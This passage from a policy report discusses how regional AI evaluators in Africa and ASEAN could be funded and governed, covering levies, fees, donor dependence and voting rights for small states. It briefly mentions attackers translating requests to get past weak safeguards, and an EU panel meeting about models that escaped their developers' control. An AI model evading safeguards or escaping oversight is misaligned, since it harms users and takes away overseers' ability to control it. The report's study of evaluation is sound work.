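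The work can also produce better safeguards. The AfriGuard team used its training data to build a small filter that performed about as well as some models up to 30 times its size. A ministry could run such a filter on modest hardware. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) notes that there has been little research on safety training in Hausa. Even a small dataset could therefore help developers.

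The main objection is that these tests, like Singapore's tests of safeguards, do not measure dangerous capabilities. Governments that treat good results on the language tests as proof that a model is safe could end up worse informed than before.

Supporters can reply that weak safeguards in one language matter to everyone, because an attacker can translate his requests into a language he does not speak. This gives developers and foreign institutes a reason to want the region's results, and perhaps to offer some of their own findings about hacking or biological risks in exchange. The argument is persuasive for models with large gaps between languages. It is weaker for models like GPT-5.6 Luna, and may weaken further as other developers catch up.

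A new team would also learn only some of the skills it needs from running language tests. Its engineers would learn to run models, keep records and check automated scores, but not to build a simulated company network or keep a model from escaping it. The founding governments could address this by setting a date, perhaps a year after the first language results, for the same team to run an existing public cyber test on an open model.

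## Paying for a regional evaluator

A foundation could pay for a shared language test with a single grant of about $109,000. A permanent evaluator needs much more money, and needs it every year, because engineers will not stay if their salaries are in doubt. In the earlier cost model, an evaluator for ASEAN's eleven members costs $15.7 million a year, made up of $8 million for the central team and its tests and $0.7 million for each member's own analysts and coordination.

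The money could come from member states, a levy on imports, AI companies, donors or a host government. Whoever pays gains some influence over the evaluator, and some of these sources are much more reliable than others.

### Assessed contributions

An assessed contribution is a membership fee that a state owes under an agreed formula. ASEAN's formula is the simplest. Its Charter requires members to contribute equally each year to the Secretariat's operating budget, so Laos owes as much as Indonesia. Projects are funded separately, and ASEAN says that money comes from its members and outside partners. Members could therefore pay for an ASEAN evaluator's office while its tests depend on funding from Japan or another partner.

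The African Union charges larger economies more. Angola, Ethiopia and Kenya joined its top tier of contributors in July 2026, according to the African Union (2026). But the African Union's *Decisions* (2025) cap members' total assessed contributions for 2026 at $200 million, and outside partners pay for about two-thirds of the budget.

| Part of the African Union's 2026 budget | $ million | Share from outside partners |
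|---|---|---|
| Running costs, mainly salaries | 169.7 | 0% |
| Programmes | 297.0 | 77% |
| Peace operations | 225.7 | 93% |
| Money passed on to other organisations | 53.6 | 98% |
| Technical help in kind | 50.0 | 95% |
| Total | 796.0 | 68% |

Officials give different figures for the share of African Union programme costs that partners pay. The African Union Commission's chairperson, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, said in December 2026 that it was about 81%, according to Xinhua's *AU leaders call for self-reliance in financing Africa's development priorities* (2026). Ghana's president, John Mahama, put it at 70%. They may have been referring to different years, or to actual spending instead of the approved budget.

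On any of these figures, member states pay the African Union's staff, while outside donors fund most of its programmes. An evaluator's sponsors should therefore try to have its engineers' salaries counted as running costs, because an evaluator classed as a programme would probably depend on donors from the start.

States also pay less than they owe. Thirteen of the African Union's 55 members paid nothing towards its regular budget in 2024, and in a typical year the union collects less than two-thirds of what it is due, according to The New Statesman's *John Mahama urges African leaders to enforce import levy for AU funding* (2026). An evaluator that expected $8 million and received two-thirds of it would be $2.7 million short.

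The year 2027 is a bad time to ask the African Union for new money. In mid-2026 Youssouf said that the union had 30% of the staff and about 25% of the budget it needed, according to Channel Africa's *AU operating with only 30% of its required staffing levels*. He expected an austerity budget for 2027.

### Import levies

In 2016 African leaders agreed to fund the African Union with a 0.2% levy on eligible goods from outside the continent. An importer would pay $200 on a shipment worth $100,000. The levy raises money as goods are imported, so finance ministers do not have to find it each year. If every member applied the levy, it could raise about $1.2 billion a year, six times the current cap on assessed contributions. An $8 million evaluator would use less than 1% of that.

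Only 18 of the African Union's 55 members apply the levy, and at the pace of the past eight years the other 37 would need about 150 years to follow. Amani Africa's *African Union's financing envoy calls for financing sovereignty* (2026) reports that the number applying it rose from 16 in 2018 to 17 in 2025. SABC News' *AU calls for united response to crises* reports that Burundi has since written the levy into its budget law.

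West Africa shows that a levy can work. ECOWAS, the region's economic community, charges 0.5% on imports from non-member states. allAfrica's *Ecowas Parliament Adopts UA19,636,030 for 2026 Budget* reports that the levy should cover 98.64% of the ECOWAS Parliament's 2026 budget. But some governments have fallen behind in handing over the money, and the parliament has threatened them with sanctions. Even where customs collects the levy reliably, the finance ministry may keep the proceeds.

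A new levy for AI evaluation alone would be hard to justify. A fixed share of the existing levy, which governments are already discussing, is a more realistic request. Ghana proposed a declaration with concrete commitments at a special session on funding that the African Union's foreign and finance ministers held in Accra in November 2026 (allAfrica's *Ghana Proposes Accra Declaration, Pledges Ratification of AU Financial Institutions By 2027* (2026)). Mahama expects to chair the African Union in 2027 and wants governments to enforce the levy. An evaluator's sponsors should make their request before members commit any new revenue elsewhere.

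### Fees on the companies

The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms pay for their own supervision. The European Commission estimates its costs for the coming year, divides them equally among the services it supervises, then adjusts each share for the service's number of users in the EU. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit (European Commission, 2023).

The system brings in money reliably. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) says that the Commission charged €54.8 million in 2025 for its work in 2026, and that every company paid on time. The charge averaged about €2.3 million for each of the 24 services under supervision. The Commission had forecast costs of €58.2 million for 2025 but spent only €42.6 million, partly because it hired staff later than planned. It will take the difference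 into account when it estimates its costs for 2027.

Companies have still challenged the fees in court, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's 2023 fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in the decisions addressed to each company, but the law required it to do so in general rules. The judges found no fault with the duty to pay, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission's decisions setting the supervisory fee* (2025). They left the fees in place for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, to give the Commission time to correct the method.

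Both judgments were under appeal in March 2026, among 11 pending cases about the fees. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reported that Meta expected a bill of €11 million for 2024, so a long lawsuit can be worth its cost. The Commission does not seem to have hurried to settle how to count users, the cause of the dispute. *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that the Commission had given this work a lower priority. A region that wants to charge AI companies should put the whole fee formula in the law from the start.

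The EU charges such fees under only some of its technology laws. The Commission had no plans for one under the Digital Markets Act, which covers competition, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*. The AI Act also has no comparable annual fee for general-purpose models. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the EU's general budget pays for it. Most of that budget comes from member states in proportion to their national income, so Malta pays very little for the Office. The Office also has to compete with farming, research and other EU spending for the money to hire the staff it still lacks.

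The platform formula would work poorly for charging AI developers, because a company without profits pays nothing. OpenAI has lost billions of dollars a year while its sales have grown. A fee on regional revenue would work better. If OpenAI earns $260 million a year in Southeast Asia, as assumed earlier, a 1% fee would raise $2.6 million from OpenAI alone, a third of the evaluator's central costs. But ASEAN cannot charge companies directly, so each member would have to pass its own law.

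A compulsory fee also creates less of a conflict of interest than it might seem, because the company cannot stop paying when it dislikes a finding. In December 2025, when the platforms' fees were due, the Commission imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million on X.

### A host government or an endowment

A host government can usually provide money fastest. Malaysia set aside 926 million ringgit, a little over $200 million, for its year as ASEAN chair in 2025, according to Bernama's *Government Sets Aside RM926 Mln To Manage ASEAN 2025 Chairmanship*. That would cover a regional evaluator's central costs for about 25 years. As host of the safety network's secretariat, Malaysia would be the natural first funder if the network began to run tests.

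If the host government pays every salary, the evaluator could in effect become one of its departments. The government can then discourage a report on a company that is building data centres in its country, even without a formal veto. To reduce this risk, the host could pay for the building and security while the members as a group pay the engineers' salaries.

An endowment gives more independence but needs a large sum upfront. The Caribbean Court of Justice began work in 2005 with a $100 million trust fund, so that governments that lost cases could not punish it through its budget. The African Union's Peace Fund holds about $400 million, and the 2026 budget uses $17.6 million of its interest, equal to 4.4% of the fund. At that rate, an evaluator would need an endowment of about $180 million to provide $8 million a year. African banks might contribute, since Afreximbank pledged $210 million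 to the Peace Fund over three years, but they would probably want to see a working team first.

### Who pays for the work now

In Africa, much of the identifiable money for AI safety comes from abroad. The main programme is AI for Development (AI4D), funded by Britain's foreign ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre. It supports the Cape Town hub, its twelfth AI research laboratory and its second in South Africa. Its listed research outputs include the white paper by Segun and colleagues that called for an African AI safety institute. Foreign funding does not make the proposal wrong, but African governments still have to show that they want the institute enough to pay for it.

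Other funders use the word "evaluation" to mean measuring how AI tools affect people's lives. The AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact will run experiments of this kind in Africa and Asia, for instance to find out whether a tutoring program raises pupils' marks. Governments need to know this before they buy such programs, but the experiments do not test models for dangerous capabilities. The alliance has £2.75 million, including £1 million from the British government, and its partners include Canada's research centre and the foundation Community Jameel. iAfrica reports that the alliance is part of a wider $7.5 million partnership with Google.org, Google's charitable arm.

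Southeast Asia relies on national budgets and foreign partners. Singapore pays for its own institute. The January 2026 statement by ASEAN and Japan mentions an ASEAN programme on AI governance and safety testing, and a training-focused partnership programme for the safety network. It gives no amounts for either.

ASEAN's safety network has no published formula for sharing its costs. Under the declaration that created the network, ministers were to define a "sustainable funding model" and Malaysia was to coordinate a proposal, according to CADE. By early December 2026 the ministers did not appear to have announced who would pay for the network after it opened. A voluntary network can operate with a few officials on their home governments' payrolls, but a testing team needs more than that.

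### What happens when donors pay

Short grants waste time. A team with a three-year grant may spend its first six months hiring, and in the last six months its best people will be looking for other jobs, which leaves two years of full work. The engineers may then join a developer or a richer country's institute, taking with them their knowledge of how to run the tests. A regional body has to keep the same people long enough for them to use what they learn from testing one model when they test the next.

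Donors also influence which topics an evaluator studies, usually without dictating its conclusions. An aid ministry has to show its parliament that people's lives have improved, so it will more readily fund training or research on harm to women than a simulated bank network. Both kinds of work are worth doing, but if governments want work like the simulated network and no donor offers to pay for it, their evaluator will not do it.

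Money shortages can also affect security. Selma Malika Haddadi, deputy chairperson of the African Union Commission, said in 2025 that shortages had "significantly hindered" the application of security and safety standards, according to Amani Africa. She was speaking about the African Union in general, but if an AI evaluator had the same problem, a developer would have a good reason to refuse it access to a model without safeguards.

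Gifts from developers are the most difficult case. A company can stop giving after one unfavorable report, and the evaluator's staff know this when they write it. Free use of a model is also a gift, worth up to $125,000 for ten long test runs on Mythos. An evaluator could accept such help if it published the value and kept enough money to pay for the runs itself.

Refusing donor money would often mean having no evaluator at all, and some donor-supported bodies do become independent. Britain's aid department helped build up the Rwanda Revenue Authority from the late 1990s, and Rwanda now funds it itself. But a tax authority can easily show a finance minister that it raises more money than it costs, whereas an AI evaluator mostly prevents losses, which are much harder to count in a budget.

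Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, is a more worrying precedent. It has existed for almost a decade, and the COVID-19 pandemic showed clearly why the continent needed it. Yet partners are due to supply $66.7 million of its $79.4 million budget for 2026, and members' assessed contributions only $7.3 million. Member states pay for nearly all of its basic running costs, so a small core could survive if the partners left, but most of its programmes could not.

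The Mekong River Commission, which serves Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and Vietnam, falls between the two. It cut its staff sharply in the mid-2010s after donors reduced their support, and its members have since pledged to fund it fully by 2030. States setting up a new evaluator could write such a date into its founding agreement and raise their contributions each year until then, instead of waiting for a funding crisis.

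### Dividing $15.7 million among ASEAN's members

The table divides the full illustrative cost in three ways, using rough estimates of each economy's size in 2025. The shares in the last column are also based on GDP, but no member pays more than 25% of the total or less than $50,000.

| Member | GDP ($ billion) | Equal shares ($ million) | By GDP ($ million) | By GDP, with limits ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
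| Indonesia | 1,440 | 1.43 | 5.42 | 3.93 |
| Singapore | 570 | 1.43 | 2.15 | 2.45 |
| Thailand | 560 | 1.43 | 2.11 | 2.41 |
| Philippines | 490 | 1.43 | 1.84 | 2.11 |
| Vietnam | 490 | 1.43 | 1.84 | 2.11 |
| Malaysia | 470 | 1.43 | 1.77 | 2.02 |
| Myanmar | 65 | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Cambodia | 50 | 1.43 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Laos | 17 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Brunei | 16 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Timor-Leste | 2 | 1.43 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

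Equal shares would be very hard on Timor-Leste. It would pay $1.43 million, about 0.07% of its GDP, which is equivalent to Indonesia paying $1 billion. Singapore, the richest member per person, would pay $0.7 million less than under the GDP formula. Timor-Leste might reasonably decline to join and go without the evaluator's warnings, which it could not produce itself.

Equal shares keep the evaluator from depending on its largest members. Each state supplies 9% of the money, so no single departure would close the laboratory, and a small state can say it has paid as much as any other. But the budget can grow only as fast as the poorest members can afford. If the evaluator needed another $1 million for a new cyber range, Laos would owe $91,000 of it, more than its whole annual bill under the GDP formula.

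Under the GDP formula, Indonesia pays 35% of the total and the six largest economies together pay 96%. The other five pay too little to gain influence by threatening to withhold their money, whatever the voting rules, while Indonesia could stop the work by being late with one payment. The 25% limit reduces that risk and adds fairly little to the others' bills, with Singapore's rising by about $300,000.

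Governments also have to decide whether to share the whole $15.7 million or only the $8 million for the central team. If they share only the central cost by GDP, Timor-Leste owes less than $4,000 but still has to find $0.7 million for its own analysts and coordination. If they share everything, Indonesia and Singapore help to pay officials in Dili, which their parliaments may not like. Donors could instead cover the national costs of the poorer members. A Japanese grant for analysts in Timor-Leste and Laos, for example, would give Japan little influence over the regional team's findings.

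No funding formula covers all the staff time that governments would spend on a regional evaluator. ASEAN already holds hundreds of meetings a year, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and a small ministry may have to send the same official to several of them.

### Four tests of a funding plan

Members should pay at least half of the central costs from the first year, and all of the permanent engineers' salaries within five years. Donors could still fund training, new languages and extra tests. If governments will not pay half of $8 million between them, they probably do not want the evaluator enough to act on its reports.

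Members should commit funding for at least three years and give a year's notice before leaving. Few good engineers will move to Nairobi or Kuala Lumpur for a job funded for only twelve months.

No donor should supply more than 20% of the central budget. Developers should contribute only through compulsory fees or through free use of their models, which the evaluator must disclose. Members also need a limit, but it can be a little higher because they are accountable for the evaluator in a way that donors are not.

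The evaluator should also hold $4 million in reserve, enough to cover six months of central costs. The African Union shows how easily a reserve can be spent on ordinary costs. In July 2025, its ministers noted that their reserve fund was limited and, in the same decision, took another $2.7 million from it, including $1.2 million for staff at the continental free trade secretariat.

These limits matter most when contributions fall short. Suppose members owe $4 million and donors have promised another $4 million. Members then pay only two-thirds of what they owe, and a donor that supplies 20% of the budget leaves. The evaluator is short by about $2.9 million a year, and its reserve lasts 16 months, which should be enough time to find another donor. If a single donor had supplied the whole $4 million and left, the reserve would last nine months.

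## Giving small members a voice

A small state that relies on a regional laboratory gets test results it could not produce itself, but it may lose its say over what is tested. Suppose Togo lends its only AI evaluator to an African laboratory and stops testing models at home. In the first year, the laboratory will probably ask what Togo needs. Five years later, Togo may want a test on mobile-money fraud while larger members want one on biological weapons. By then, there may be nobody left in Lomé who knows enough to write a convincing proposal or to notice when a reassuring report is based on a weak test.

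Togo's contribution would be too small to give it much influence, so it needs rights that do not depend on money or on having many experts. The EU gives its small members several such rights in AI supervision, although most are new.

### What an EU member can ask for

Each of the 27 member states has one representative on the AI Board, so Malta's vote counts as much as Germany's. The representatives serve for three years, and one of them chairs the Board. The AI Office provides the secretariat and attends without voting. But the Board mainly advises and cannot order the Office to test a model.

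A national authority can also ask the Commission to use its powers over a developer, including the power to test a model. If the authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office for help. The office then has 30 days to supply any information it considers relevant.

National authorities can also request experts from the Act's scientific panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) requires an authority to explain why it needs them and gives the AI Office two weeks from receiving a complete request to decide. If the Office agrees, the Commission appoints a lead expert and two colleagues. The Office must consider whether every state can still get experts, which should keep a few large authorities from taking up all the panel's time. It must give reasons for a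 refusal, but the regulation provides no appeal. The AI Act also allows fees for this help, which could discourage small authorities from asking.

It is too early to tell how well these procedures work for small states. The panel started only in June 2026, and the Commission does not have to publish the requests it receives from national authorities.

### The scientific panel

The panel's 60 experts can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk from a model. An alert needs a majority of the members, which is 31 when the panel is full. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, but this period restarts if it asks for more information. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. If the Commission agrees, only the lead expert and two colleagues may see the documents.

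The European Commission must appoint one to three experts from each EU state to the panel, as long as suitable people apply. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. The Commission lists all 60 members by country.

| Experts per country | Countries |
|---|---|
| 3 | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden |
| 2 | Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, Netherlands, Romania |
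| 1 | The other 14 EU states, Norway, Iceland |
| 0 | Liechtenstein |
| 11 in total from elsewhere | Australia, Britain, Canada, China, Egypt, Switzerland, Ukraine, United States |

Malta has one expert for about half a million people, while Germany has one for every 28 million. Even so, the seven countries with three experts each have 21 together, enough to request a developer's documents without anyone else's support, while the 14 EU states with one expert each have too few. Nationality may matter little in practice, because the experts serve in a personal capacity and are not allowed to take instructions from their governments.

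People from smaller countries have done well on the panel. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair. Denmark's only member, Dan Saattrup Smart, created the EuroEval language tests.

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about models that had escaped their developers' control. Five days later, Euronews reported on the EU's response in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission has not said whether the panel's advice influenced that response, and it does not appear to have announced any formal alert.

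The rules make it easier for the panel to help the AI Office than to challenge it. The Office and the Commission's research centre provide the panel's secretariat, which must agree to any procedures the panel adopts. Experts get paid for tasks the Office requests, but the regulation provides no pay for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. One member, Alessandro Abate, is also the Office's lead scientific adviser. Panel members must be independent of AI companies, but the regulation does not require the same independence from the Office. A regional evaluator should pay each expert for a few days of independent work a year and keep its own advisers off the panel that checks its work.

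Recruiting a balanced panel also took nearly a year. Applications opened on 16 June 2025 and the Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

### How small EU states gain influence

The clearest evidence of small states' influence comes from outside these procedures. Cyprus, with about a million people, chaired the Council of the EU, in which national ministers negotiate laws, in the first half of 2026. In the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 9 June 2026* (2026), the Cypriot deputy minister Nicodemos Damianou counts the May agreement to amend the AI Act among the achievements of those six months. Ireland took over in July. The chair influences timing and compromises more than a law's main idea, because the Commission drafts the laws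 and the chair should be neutral. Each country also chairs only once every thirteen and a half years.

Small states such as Estonia and Luxembourg can also prepare a common position with allies, which makes them harder to ignore. Ministers from the D9+, a group of digitally advanced member states, met in Luxembourg the day before the June meeting (Council of the EU, *Outcomes of the D9+ Ministerial meeting*, 2026).

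A government can also lend an official to the Commission, usually for up to four years. The official learns how the Commission works and brings that knowledge home. But the home government normally keeps paying the salary, and the official must work in the Commission's interests during that time. An authority with two AI specialists would also have only one left while the other was away.

### Hungary's proposal for safety teams

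Hungary has fewer than ten million people, about 2% of the EU's population. In October 2026 it published an informal discussion paper that proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. The experts would work with developers while a model was being developed and tested. Bede (2026) reports that the experts could assess the model's risks and, if necessary, slow down or stop its development.

The proposal got attention, but by early December the Council did not appear to have adopted it, and the Commission did not appear to have proposed a law to carry it out. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, was still promoting it when EU ministers met in Brussels on 1 December. He said governments had to move beyond studies and ministerial declarations, and that voluntary promises from companies were not enough.

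Hungary cannot force a vote, because only the Commission can normally propose EU legislation. A law based on the proposal would then need support from at least 15 states with 65% of the EU's population, and from the European Parliament. The law would also have to settle whether the EU can supervise models before release, which is still disputed under the AI Act. Most of the teams would have to work in the United States, where the EU cannot force a company to let them in.

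Tanács pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made similar suggestions. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic had committed to accepting outside evaluators inside the company. It did so before Hungary published its paper, so the paper did not prompt the commitment, but the commitment shows that the proposal is not far-fetched. Hungary, a mid-sized state, put the proposal before 26 other governments with only a short paper and a persistent minister.

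### Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein take part in the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA) Agreement. They adopt much of the EU's market law but have no vote in the Council or the Parliament. Their experts can comment while the Commission is drafting a law, when the text is easiest to change.

The EU marks the AI Act as relevant to the European Economic Area (EEA), but the Act does not bind Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, the EEA's three non-EU members, until a joint committee adds it to the EEA Agreement. The committee had not done so by late 2025, and it is unclear whether it has since. Norway published a draft law in 2025 that would apply the Act there.

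Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein attend the AI Board as observers, without a vote. The appointment rules for the scientific panel, however, treat them like EU members. Norway and Iceland each have an expert on the panel, but Liechtenstein, with about 40,000 people, has none.

These countries can refuse an EU law, but the EU may then suspend the related part of the agreement. Norway's government refused a postal directive in 2011, and its successor dropped the objection two years later. Norway has little reason to refuse EU laws on AI, because if the Commission makes OpenAI fix a model, Norwegians will probably get the fixed version too.

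African states outside the proposed four-country group would be in a position somewhat like Norway's, since they would receive the group's urgent warnings but would not decide what it tests. They would lose less than Norway does, because the group could not bind them to anything. The group could still offer them places on its expert panel and a chance to comment on its yearly plan.

### Where power would lie in Africa and Southeast Asia

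Both obvious voting rules would be unfair in a 55-member African body. If each state had one vote, the 28 smallest members would have a majority with only about a tenth of the population. If votes were proportional to population, the seven largest members would have about half of them. Neither rule takes account of where the experts are. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, has more than 100 million people but would probably depend on Kenyan or South African evaluators.

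The EU's nationality rule would not work for the African Union either. One expert from each member would fill 55 of 60 places, and many governments might have no suitable candidate. A panel of 20 would be more practical, with at least three experts from each of the Union's five regions and no more than two from any country. Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa could then hold at most eight of the 20 places between them. With a limit of three per country, they could hold 12, a majority.

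ASEAN's consensus rule lets Laos block a test but not obtain one. If the laboratory is in Singapore and the secretariat in Kuala Lumpur, Singaporean engineers will probably write the first draft of the test plan, and Malaysian officials will decide when the members discuss it. A Lao official who receives a finished draft a week before the meeting has little real choice. Indonesia could have the same problem despite its size if it had few evaluators.

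### Seven rules and what they cost in speed

Members should vote on the yearly test plan and the budget, but never on test findings. In Africa, a plan could pass if most states voted for it and those states represented most of the population. In ASEAN, members could seek consensus until a fixed date, and last year's plan would continue if they had not agreed by then. The vote might take two or three months each year, but it would not delay tests of new models because members would already have agreed on the plan.

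A small rotating board can settle problems during the year because its members can hold a video call the same day. The African Union's Peace and Security Council is a useful precedent, with 15 members from Africa's five regions and no vetoes. If 55 states took equal turns on a board of that size, each would serve about two years in every seven. But the Council allows re-election, and Nigeria has held a seat almost continuously, so an AI board should require every state to take a break between terms. New members need a few months to learn the work, so only half the board should change at once.

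*The right to request a test.* Each member should be able to request some tests that the others cannot block, as long as the tests are safe and feasible. If a test takes two weeks, one team can run about 24 a year. One request a year from each of ASEAN's 11 members would take up almost half of the team's time. One from each African Union member would occupy more than two teams all year, so an African evaluator might guarantee each state one test every three years, or about 18 a year in total. Of the seven rules, this rule slows the evaluator the most, because a team working on a request from Togo cannot test the newest frontier model. The evaluator should be able to postpone a request for an urgent case, but only once.

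A member needs the model's answers and the scoring rules to question a report properly. For instance, its experts could recount refusals under a different rule, even after the developer had ended access to the model. The evaluator can open these records to cleared officials on the day it issues the report, which takes almost no time. Letting members comment beforehand would delay the report by a week or more, and should never be done for an urgent warning.

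The European Medicines Agency publishes the views of committee members who disagree with its opinion on a medicine. An AI evaluator could do the same, giving dissenters ten days after the report is published to explain their views so that they can't delay it. A developer may quote the dissent to discredit an unwelcome finding, and a government may press its expert to disagree. Dissenters should therefore sign their statements and give technical reasons.

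The evaluator should reserve some rotating posts for people from members with few experts and pay their salaries itself, since a state such as Togo cannot afford to pay someone who works elsewhere. If a newcomer needs six months to become useful, that takes up half of a one-year posting but only a sixth of a three-year one. Team leaders should rotate less often than junior staff, but they should not always come from the same country.

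Members should be free to leave and to keep the reports they have received and any tests they wrote. African governments have seen recent departures from a regional body, as Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left ECOWAS in January 2025, a year after announcing their decision. The greater danger for small members is that the host leaves. If Singapore withdrew from an ASEAN evaluator, the others could lose their laboratory in a day. The host should have to keep the service running during its notice period and give the other members copies of the tests and records, though rebuilding elsewhere could still take a year.

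### Signs of dependence

An early sign that a member has become dependent is that it stops making requests. Its government may be satisfied, but it may also have nobody left who can write a request. The evaluator should publish how many requests each member makes and how long each request takes. If Singapore's requests take six weeks and Cambodia's take six months, the right to a test is not guaranteed in practice.

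How often members disagree with the reports is another useful measure. Eleven governments with different languages, banks and political systems are unlikely to agree with every report for three years. If they seem to, their officials may be forwarding the summaries without reading the records.

It is also a bad sign if staff from small members never return home, or return to jobs unrelated to AI. The state has then paid for a regional expert but still has nobody to advise its own ministers on AI.

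A yearly exercise would test this more directly. The evaluator would give each member the records of an old test without the conclusions. Two national officials would then have a week to work out what the model did and which local systems it could have threatened. They could ask other governments for help, but not the regional team. A state that fails should get the next training place. If most members fail two years in a row, the evaluator should run fewer tests and spend the time training members' officials.
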